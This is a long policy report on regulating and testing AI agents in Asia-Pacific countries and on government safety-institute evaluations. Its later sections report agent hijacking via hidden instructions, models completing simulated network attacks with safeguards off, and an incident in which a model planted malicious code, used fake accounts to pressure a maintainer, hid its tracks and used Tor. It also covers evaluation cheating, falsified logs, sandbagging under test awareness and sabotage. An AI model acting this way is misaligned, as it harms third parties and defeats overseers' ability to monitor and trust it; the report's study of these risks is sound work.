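Contracts may leave consumers worse off. According to Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents*, the discussion paper warns that, without intervention, each company in the chain will rely on disclaimers and the burden will fall on end users. The discussion paper suggests studying legal presumptions that would help claimants and simpler ways to resolve disputes, but it makes no policy recommendations.

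*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes the more fundamental criticism that Singapore's framework and several others assume good design can make people meaningfully accountable, and it presents a theorem on the limits of this assumption. IMDA's discussion paper partly supports this criticism by accepting that an agent may cause unexpected harm even after everyone involved has taken the relevant precautions. The criticism applies less to the framework's first part, because a spending limit reduces the damage whether or not anyone can tell who was to blame.

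Others question the motive for keeping the rules voluntary. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, which covers Singapore's AI policy in general, argues that the country designs its policies to reassure international investors and companies. The government is open about wanting to leave room for business. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) describes an approach that combines guardrails with "space for innovation".

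On 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering additional protection as systems become more autonomous. The next day, a senior minister of state told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). The central bank plans to consult financial firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need.

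## What have China, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia begun?

China has written far more policy specifically for agents than the other four countries. It has a national policy, a technical standard and several sets of security advice, and it is drafting mandatory security requirements. Australia has guidance for its government agencies. Japan has added agents to its general AI guidelines, South Korea's privacy commission has promised standards for them, and India relies on general guidelines and existing law.

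### China's targets for using agents

China set targets for the use of agents before it wrote rules for them. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), a cabinet policy known in English as "AI+", calls for adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Because the targets combine agents with smart devices, China might meet them without most people using an agent.

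The cabinet issued that policy in August 2025. Two months later, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) described China's regulation of agents as "nascent". In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which promotes agents in industry.

### Official warnings about OpenClaw

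The first prominent warnings concerned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the ITU's Study Group 17 is also examining. It became popular in China in early 2026 under the nickname "lobster". It lets people control a computer through ordinary language, so they often give it wide access. On 10 March the national computer emergency response centre warned that its default security settings were weak, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). An attacker who gained control could steal passwords, and the software could also delete data by accident.

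A day later, a vulnerability database under MIIT issued "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that these cover office work, IT operations, personal assistance and financial trading. The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), warns that false information planted in a trading agent's memory can lead to bad trades, and that an out-of-control agent may place one order after another. It recommends having people review important operations and installing a circuit breaker, which stops trading in an emergency.

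All users are advised to install the official version, keep it off the public internet, follow least privilege and refuse any add-on "skill" that asks for a password or tells them to run a script. Most of this is sensible, but users are also told not to read untrusted documents. That is hardly practical for an assistant that handles email, so narrow permissions are a more realistic defence.

*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the emergency centre and the Cyberspace Security Association of China followed on 22 March with recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Huanqiu also carried a warning to industrial companies that OpenClaw might ignore an operator and send wrong commands to machinery, which could stop a production line or cause an accident. The software had more than 80 known vulnerabilities by then. The warning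 advises companies not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions.

### The national policy of May 2026

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published a national policy on agents with MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the policy defines agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition is broader than the one the six cyber security agencies published a week earlier, because it does not require a language model or software tools. The policy also covers "embodied agents", such as robots that clean or work in warehouses.

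Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the policy, which distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. For example, a phone assistant that manages household bills might have to leave the decision to take out a loan to the user, get authorisation to pay an unusually large bill, and compare electricity prices on its own. This example is only illustrative, because the three agencies have not yet said which decisions belong in which group.

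Users must also keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over it. These rights mean little if a user learns of a payment only after the money has gone. To make them effective, regulators would have to require that agents pause before actions that can't be undone, or that such actions be made reversible.

The policy also divides agents by how and where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator will decide which uses to permit, and can require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting, supervision by platforms and self-regulation by industry. This division has the same weakness as the EU's AI Act, since an office agent that can pay suppliers would probably fall into the less strictly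 regulated group.

The policy has no effective date and no penalties of its own. It mostly assigns work to government bodies, so a company cannot yet look up exactly what it must register or test. China's existing laws on cyber security, data and personal information already apply to companies that use agents.

More than half of the policy's 38 numbered measures promote agents. The policy lists 19 areas for using them, from farming and tourism to government approvals, court work and "public opinion guidance". Some of these are plainly sensitive, so the state wants to expand the use of agents in areas where it also expects the strictest controls. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official connects the policy directly to the 70% target and names the risks as privacy leaks, unauthorised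 actions and loss of control over behaviour.

Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports that many Chinese experts find warnings of catastrophic loss of control overstated. They argue that such scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, while people can impose computing quotas, spending ceilings and shutdowns. The argument is sound, but it depends on the limits working. Two months after China published its policy, OpenAI's test agents got around the limits OpenAI had placed on them.

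### Chinese standards, from identity codes to emergency shutdown

The May policy calls for an "intelligent internet" in which agents have digital identities, declare what they can do and find one another through registration platforms. On 26 June the State Administration for Market Regulation published a standard for part of this system. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the standard's seven parts range from overall architecture to identity codes and tool use. The goal is a single identity management system for all agents.

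China therefore had a published standard for connecting agents while the ITU's work on the same subject was still in draft. Cao also calls the standard a guideline, which suggests companies do not have to follow it. A common system should make misbehaving agents easier to trace, and it might also help the state see who uses agents and for what. Geopolitechs warns that Chinese and American agents could end up in incompatible networks if other countries adopt different protocols. Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation industry association on agent standards, which may reduce that risk.

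Most of the security work happens in TC260, China's national committee for cyber security standards. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a new working group on AI security with 89 member organisations. These include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens, so foreign companies have some influence over the drafts.

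Under one proposal in TC260 on the data that agents handle, an agent's software would check permissions each time the agent retrieved data, called a tool or wrote to long-term memory. The software would pass on only the context needed for the next step, not the whole conversation. For high-impact uses, such as those in critical infrastructure, two people might have to verify an action.

The proposal's best idea is that copies of data should carry the same restrictions as the original. If a hospital's agent summarises a patient's record, the restrictions on the record would also apply to the summary and to any entry derived from it in the agent's memory. This would help with the deletion problem that European privacy regulators face, but it would be hard to build because the software has to track where each piece of a summary came from.

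On 1 July China's TC260 published final guidelines on deploying and using agents. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), they cover every stage from assessment to suspension and require a security assessment before use. "Require" may be too strong, because USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says the document is meant to help organisations and individuals follow existing laws. On 29 July the committee released a draft on how agents interact, open for comment until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

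The most important project is a mandatory standard on the basic security of agent applications. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting. It would apply to agents on phones, computers and wearable devices and in the cloud, and to the companies that make, develop or operate them. According to SESEC, the standard's subjects include identity, permissions, tool calls, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs and emergency shutdown. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) has added it to the official plan for mandatory standards.

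Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is unclear, that the technology is immature and that early binding rules could hinder innovation. The first objection is the most serious, because a company has to know whether the standard applies to its product. The other two are less convincing against requirements for logs and emergency shutdown, which ordinary software has had for decades. They are stronger against technical rules on how an agent should plan or remember, since developers may soon change how agents do both.

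| Chinese document | Lead body | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy on agents | CAC, MIIT and the planning agency | Published 8 May 2026 | Directs government work, with no penalties of its own |
| Standard for connecting agents | State Administration for Market Regulation | Published 26 June 2026 | Apparently voluntary |
| Guidelines on deployment and use | TC260 | Published 1 July 2026 | Voluntary, but based on binding laws |
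| Guide to secure interaction | TC260 | Draft, comments closed 12 August 2026 | None yet |
| Basic security of agent applications | CAC, with China Mobile drafting | On the official plan | Mandatory once finished and in force |

### Binding rules and "self-discipline" in China

China's interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before that date. "Agent" has a looser meaning here, since a humanlike character may do nothing but talk. The two companies' response gives some idea of how companies may react to binding requirements, and voluntary advice would be unlikely to have the same effect.

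The concern behind those measures also appears in the May policy, which warns of addiction and emotional dependence among children and older people. An agent that befriends a lonely customer and can also place orders for him could exploit him. SESEC reports that a mandatory standard on humanlike AI should be ready for publication in April 2027, a year after the CAC issued the measures. The standard for agents may take at least as long, given the dispute over its definition.

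China's government has meanwhile continued to issue voluntary documents. On 14 September it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which pays more attention to agents than earlier versions. Wen Yuheng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. So a company that ignores it could have more trouble with regulators later.

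Companies have also signed two pacts. In July, the China Internet Association released one on protecting personal information in AI agents, with Baidu among the participants, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader "self-discipline convention". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include stronger security and user protection but also faster deployment in manufacturing and commerce.

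These pacts are less independent of the state than the term "self-discipline" suggests. A research institute under MIIT led the November convention, and the May policy had called for industry associations and large companies to write such rules. The pacts may still be useful if companies publish evidence that they keep their promises, because outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell a commitment to security from a commitment to sell more agents.

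### Australia's guidance for its own government

Australia is best known in this field for the cyber security guidance it led with its Five Eyes partners. Its Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital standards for the federal government, has separately added an addendum on agentic AI to its AI technical standard. The addendum is best-practice guidance for government agencies and does not apply to private companies, though it is relevant to those that want to sell agents to the government.

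The agency describes agentic systems as ones that may plan tasks, coordinate work, trigger real-world actions by themselves, and negotiate with people, organisations or other agents. It expects the greatest benefits in high-volume public services, where agents could make decisions faster and on a larger scale. Agents could also spread mistakes just as fast.

The existing technical standard covers an AI system from design to retirement. The addendum adds eight statements, each with its own criteria. For retirement, it uses a statement in the main standard. The third column below applies each part to a hypothetical agent that processes flood relief claims.

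| Stage | What the addendum asks of agencies | Flood-relief agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life cycle | Clear decision rights and accountability, and limits on what the agent remembers and for how long | A named official answers for wrong refusals, and the agent forgets bank details once a claim closes |
| Design | Defined decision points, approvals and limits on planning | The agent collects evidence, but a person approves each refusal |
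| Data | Control over which agent receives which task and data | Medical evidence reaches only the agent that needs it |
| Training | A type of agent, model and framework that suits the use and its risk | A fixed procedure replaces free planning for simple claims |
| Evaluation | Tests of single agents and their interactions, including under attack | Testers submit a claim form with hidden instructions |
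| Integration | Tools with access controls and strict checks on input and output | The payment tool rejects any sum above the legal maximum |
| Monitoring | Detection of drift, anomalies and changes in authorisation | Staff notice that refusals have doubled since a model update |
| Decommissioning | Kill switches, a return to the last safe state and removal of leftover access | The agent loses its payment rights when the scheme ends |

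The design statement has more criteria than any of the other seven. This is sensible, because building in an approval step is much easier than adding one after the agent has started work. The entry on decommissioning covers a risk that organisations easily overlook. When the flood-relief scheme closes, nobody may remember that its agent can still reach the payment system.

The Digital Transformation Agency suggests the "human-on-the-loop" model of oversight, which the NCSC also describes. It might suit sorting claims, but it would do little to protect a family whose claim the agent wrongly refuses overnight. The design statement's approval points could add protection if the department decides to put one before each refusal.

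Agencies should also have agents produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" for people to review. These logs help, but agents can falsify them, as METR found at OpenAI, so auditors should compare an agent's explanation with independent evidence, such as the payment system's records.

The addendum covers agents that departments run, but it does not settle what happens when a citizen's own agent fills in a claim form, the question Loosemore raised in Britain.

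### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan deals with agents through its AI Guidelines for Business. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the main part sets out principles and an appendix describes how to apply them. The guidelines have separate parts for AI developers and providers. Minoda's *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) notes that the appendices also contain practical examples. The OECD lists the guidelines as non-binding.

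The new version clarifies the definition of an AI agent and calls for more human involvement in actions that affect the outside world, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. For example, a hotel's agent could draft a reply to a guest on its own, but a person should have some part in sending it or in cancelling the guest's room. AI CERTs adds that companies now use the guidelines as a checklist when they buy AI, which gives the guidelines some influence even though they are not legally binding.

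Japan also revises the guidelines often. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, counts version 1.2 as the fourth edition since April 2024. Regular revision suits agents better than the slower European standards process, but companies have to check each year whether the advice has changed.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but covers AI in general, not agents specifically. The work specific to agents comes from the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which promised in its 2026 plan to issue guidance on how agents handle data. MLex's *South Korea privacy regulator promises enforcement 'paradigm shift' in 2026* (2025) describes a broader move from punishing violations to preventing them, although the plan also includes new punitive fines.

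In February the commission set up a council of 37 experts from universities and industry. Digital Today reports that the council was to prepare standards in June for agents' use of personal data, and would pay more attention to risks that arise as data moves through a service. Earlier policy concentrated on how companies collect data and train models. The change makes sense for agents, because a company may collect an address lawfully and its agent may then pass it to a shop, a courier and a payment service.

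The commission discussed the same problem at an internal meeting on 12 March. It was concerned about prompt injection and about an agent's authority growing unintentionally as the agent links more services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026). For example, a user might allow an agent to read her email and separately allow it to manage her online accounts. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but she might not realise that together they let the agent use an emailed code to reset her passwords.

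Two later projects cover AI more broadly, not only agents. In July, PIPC (2026) published privacy guidelines for public bodies that adopt AI. From 6 to 31 August, it consulted the public on reforming the whole privacy framework for AI (PIPC, 2026). That reform could eventually produce binding rules for agents, but a consultation is an early step.

India has only general AI guidelines at the national level. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) mention agentic AI only in passing, calling AI "probabilistic, generative, agentic, and adaptive" in explaining why it could create new risks. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said the focus is on using existing laws, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines*.

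The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 included a session on agents. Digital India's *Trust, Safety and Governance Take Centre Stage at Agentic AI Roundtable* describes two panels of industry, policy and legal leaders, who discussed the move from systems that support decisions to agents that carry out complex work. A roundtable can help officials understand a subject, but it does not give companies guidance on deploying agents.

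### What each country treats as the main risk

China's government is officially concerned about agents that exceed their authority, leak data or act outside anyone's control, and its May policy repeatedly warns of "systemic" risks to society. The policy also treats slow adoption and dependence on foreign technology as dangers, which helps explain why it both restricts and promotes agents. Australia's addendum focuses more on administrative failures, such as unclear responsibility, errors that carry over from one step to the next and access that remains after it is no longer needed.

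South Korea's privacy commission focuses on personal data. Japan's revision puts more emphasis on the moment when an agent acts on the outside world. India's guidelines discuss harm from AI in general, and the country has not singled out a main risk from agents.

The Chinese, Australian and South Korean documents overlap most on permissions. All three warn that an agent may end up with more access than intended, whether through a careless installation of OpenClaw, an account that nobody closed or a chain of connected services. Of the five countries, only China has started to turn this concern into a mandatory standard for agents.

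## How do government institutes test agents, and what have they found?

China's planned standard, like any other rule on permissions or emergency shutdown, will need a way to check whether an agent complies. Much of the public work on testing agents comes from AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study advanced models. The UK's AISI runs its own tests and belongs to an international network of such institutes, whose members have tested agents together.

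### How testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot

An examiner can test a chatbot by asking it questions and marking the answers, but a tester of an agent has to examine the whole trajectory, which consists of the instruction, each tool call and its result, the reasoning the agent wrote down, and the final message. For example, suppose a company tells an agent to post the announcements in a file to the company's social media account, and one of them contains a password. If the agent posts them all and finishes with the message "All announcements posted", a tester who marks only that message would miss the leak.

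She also cannot let the agent publish real passwords, so she gives it tools that only simulate posting. Simulated tools are hard to get right. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that did not accept GitHub's usual search syntax. Agents kept using that syntax and their searches failed, which revealed nothing about their safety.

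Singapore's IMDA advises repeating tests. Repetition matters most when somebody is attacking the agent. If a hidden instruction works one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute worked with testers from the UK institute to study agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which the attacker makes the agent carry out a harmful task. New attacks succeeded much more often than established ones, and repeated attempts raised the success rate further. Resisting established attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure.

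Finally, somebody has to read the trajectories. Testers often give this job to another model, known as a judge, and then need to check the judge's work. AISI built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests and compared the monitor's verdicts with cases that people had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss some cheating, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

### The joint exercise of 2025

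The international network published its first joint exercise on agents in July 2025 and a full report on it in January 2026. The participants came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. The United States did not take part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), although the cyber security tests used software its institute had written. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

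Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its testers used 156 tasks of three kinds in English, and the participants translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They tested two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller one that anyone can download.

| Kind of task | Example | How the agent passes |
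|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmful | Find a fake passport | It refuses outright |
| The user's task is harmless, but the material contains a hidden instruction | Read a file that says to send the user's money to a stranger | It ignores or refuses the hidden instruction without refusing the user's task |
| The user's task is harmless but unclear or risky | Email a contact when several people have the same name | It asks which person the user means, or otherwise completes the task safely |

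The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best results for particular risks reached about 99%. The models and topics differed, so Seah and colleagues treat the comparison only as a sign that safety may be harder to achieve in agents.

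An agent failed a task if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. A model that passed 46% of the tasks therefore did not do harm in all of the other 54%. An incompetent agent can get a bad safety score without being dangerous, and a more capable version might score better or might complete more of the harmful tasks, so separate scores for each kind of task are more informative than a single total.

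The comparison of languages is less reliable still. English came out slightly ahead overall, but only for the larger model. Translating the tools, which are pieces of code, also caused errors. Sometimes the translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the agent failed. Each language had only one run per model, and a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

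### How good were the automated judges?

Two other models judged the trajectories, and native speakers then annotated the same trajectories. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the native speakers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The two agents' average scores differed by 23 percentage points, so the second judge's disagreement rate was at least as large as the difference a buyer might want to measure.

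The judges were usually too lenient. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified this as harmless. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. People counted that as a failure because the agent had already done part of the harm, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. In Mandarin Chinese, though, both judges were stricter than the people.

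Human annotators also disagreed with one another. For example, they might disagree about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Most patients would probably expect the agent to do this, but annotators who reason from a rule about personal data may find it unacceptable. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. Their first instructions to the judges listed only ways to fail, which led the judges to flag some successful results, so the team rewrote the instructions to define passing as well. France's institute went further and tried telling the judge the type of each task, which the testers already knew.

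### What the cyber security tests taught about method

The UK led the cyber security part of the exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the EU's AI Office ran these tests with two other members, the UK and Australia. They used "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string as proof. One set had 40 professional-level tasks, and another had 79 that were generally easier. Two models that anyone can download attempted each task ten times, while the testers changed one setting at a time.

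The choice of task set affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single run would have measured its ability poorly. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove, and another five reduced it only slightly further.

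Testers limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, an agent may process, because tokens cost money. One of the models used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder set, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model was using the tokens on unproductive approaches. However, AISI has since shown that raising such limits changes the measured capability of newer agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of progress. A tester who kept the old limit today could badly underestimate a model.

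The scores are for models from mid-2025 or earlier, and models have advanced a great deal since. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. By May, two newer models had exceeded that trend. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later joint exercise, although the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on best practice. The advice on trajectories, tools and judges remains useful, but the pass rates are too old to use for assessing an agent on sale now.

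### AISI's simulated company networks

A single capture-the-flag task tests one step of an attack. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks of computers and services, to test whether an agent can carry out a complete attack. The agent starts with some access to the network and has to work its way through. For example, it might find a password on an office computer, use it to enter a file server, and find an administrator's account details there.

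One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts a month later and was the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower.

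AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. This makes it a better test than the earlier ranges, where the designers had planted a way in.

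The table includes times and costs for Zero Energy from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Range | Model | Date of results | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
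| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

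Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but not of a perfect one. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve runs about once in twenty such tests. The cost matters more to a potential victim than the exact success rate, because at $168 an attempt, an attacker could afford to fail quite often.

### What the network tests leave out

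AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the Zero Energy results show what a model could do for somebody who got around those safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could make the public version do. Safeguards may offer less protection over time, because anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove them. In July, AISI found that on cyber tasks, leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps.

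Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the models a head start. The results may therefore overstate how easily the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point, so a rerun with the correct access would be worth the modest cost.

The most important omission is that nobody was defending the network. A real company may have software that raises an alarm and staff who disconnect an infected machine, and an attack that takes fifteen hours gives them many chances to notice it. But plenty of companies have no one watching at night, and Zero Energy follows many good security practices that such companies neglect. The results should therefore worry a medium-sized manufacturer, though they are little guide to the risk for a bank with a large security team.

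On the day AISI published its findings, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### When AISI's own tests reached real people

Cyber ranges measure what an agent can do when told to attack. In July 2026, AISI inadvertently discovered that some agents would also go beyond their instructions. Its August incident report describes how they acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

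In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. According to AISI (2026), it submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but no real-world harm resulted. Forkast reports that when the agent came under public scrutiny, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Its use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, finally set off AISI's alarm.

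Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI said both of its agent's actions involved using the internet in ways the instructions forbade, Shepparton News reported. The other five models AISI tested took no unsanctioned actions in these runs. The runs were cyber tests under permissive conditions, so the results are not an estimate of how often an office agent would misbehave.

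In an earlier incident, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible test, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage. OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so such behaviour is not a rare fault in one model. Testers would be wise to confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to a persistent agent, and to assume that the agent will look for a way around it anyway.

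AISI has since improved its sandboxing and monitoring, and has investigated why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

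The second finding is more troubling. A model that can correctly say an attack would hurt someone, and attacks anyway, needs limits that do not depend on its own judgement. Clearer labels on real systems might have solved the problem if the model had only been mistaken about where it was.

### What if a model suspects that it is being tested?

Models that believe a situation is only a test are a wider problem for testers. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model which recognises a test may deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks, or act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would. Its results would then be of little use for predicting how it behaves outside tests.

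Models can pick up clues from the test environment. In the joint exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number did so, but added that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. OpenClaw still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

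By late 2026, at least one leading model routinely considered that it might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic took a different measurement of the same model, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. Suspicion of a test was connected to the model's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

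Neither figure measures how much the suspicion changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is cheema's main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), and it is a fair one. It would be more useful to know whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched. Testers could check this by running the same scenario with and without obvious clues that it is a test and comparing the results, although this works only if they can remove the clues.

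A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects an examiner, which makes the test too reassuring. Mythos 5 instead used its suspicion as a reason to attack, and a developer might dismiss the attack as play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that everything is simulated. This is the right policy because an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones can still harm them.

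Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers recreated the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. The answer matters to companies deciding whether to trust the newer models with their systems.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing sabotage in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to undermine safety research. In later tests of this kind, no model sabotaged the research unprompted. When testers had the models continue from a point where sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI says these results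 are also limited by models' growing awareness of being tested. The 7% is probably better evidence than the findings of no sabotage, because a model trying to impress an examiner would have had good reason to stop.

### What do developers publish about their agents?

Government institutes test only a small number of models, usually the most advanced ones, while customers buy finished agents with particular tools and permissions. For information about these agents, the public depends mostly on what developers choose to publish.

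The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of these developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private, but customers cannot tell them apart from developers that did no testing.

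A safety report on the underlying model is only a partial substitute for testing the agent itself. It can describe how readily the model follows a hidden instruction, but not whether a particular office agent has permission to act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate found that a harness can matter as much as the model, so an institute's result for GPT-6.2 Astra in one harness may not hold for a product that runs the same model in another.

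### Does any rule depend on these tests?

No law in the EU, the UK or Singapore requires an agent to pass one of these institutes' tests before release. The EU comes closest. Its AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and then restrict it, but the Act sets no pass mark for a government test. Singapore's testing kit is voluntary.

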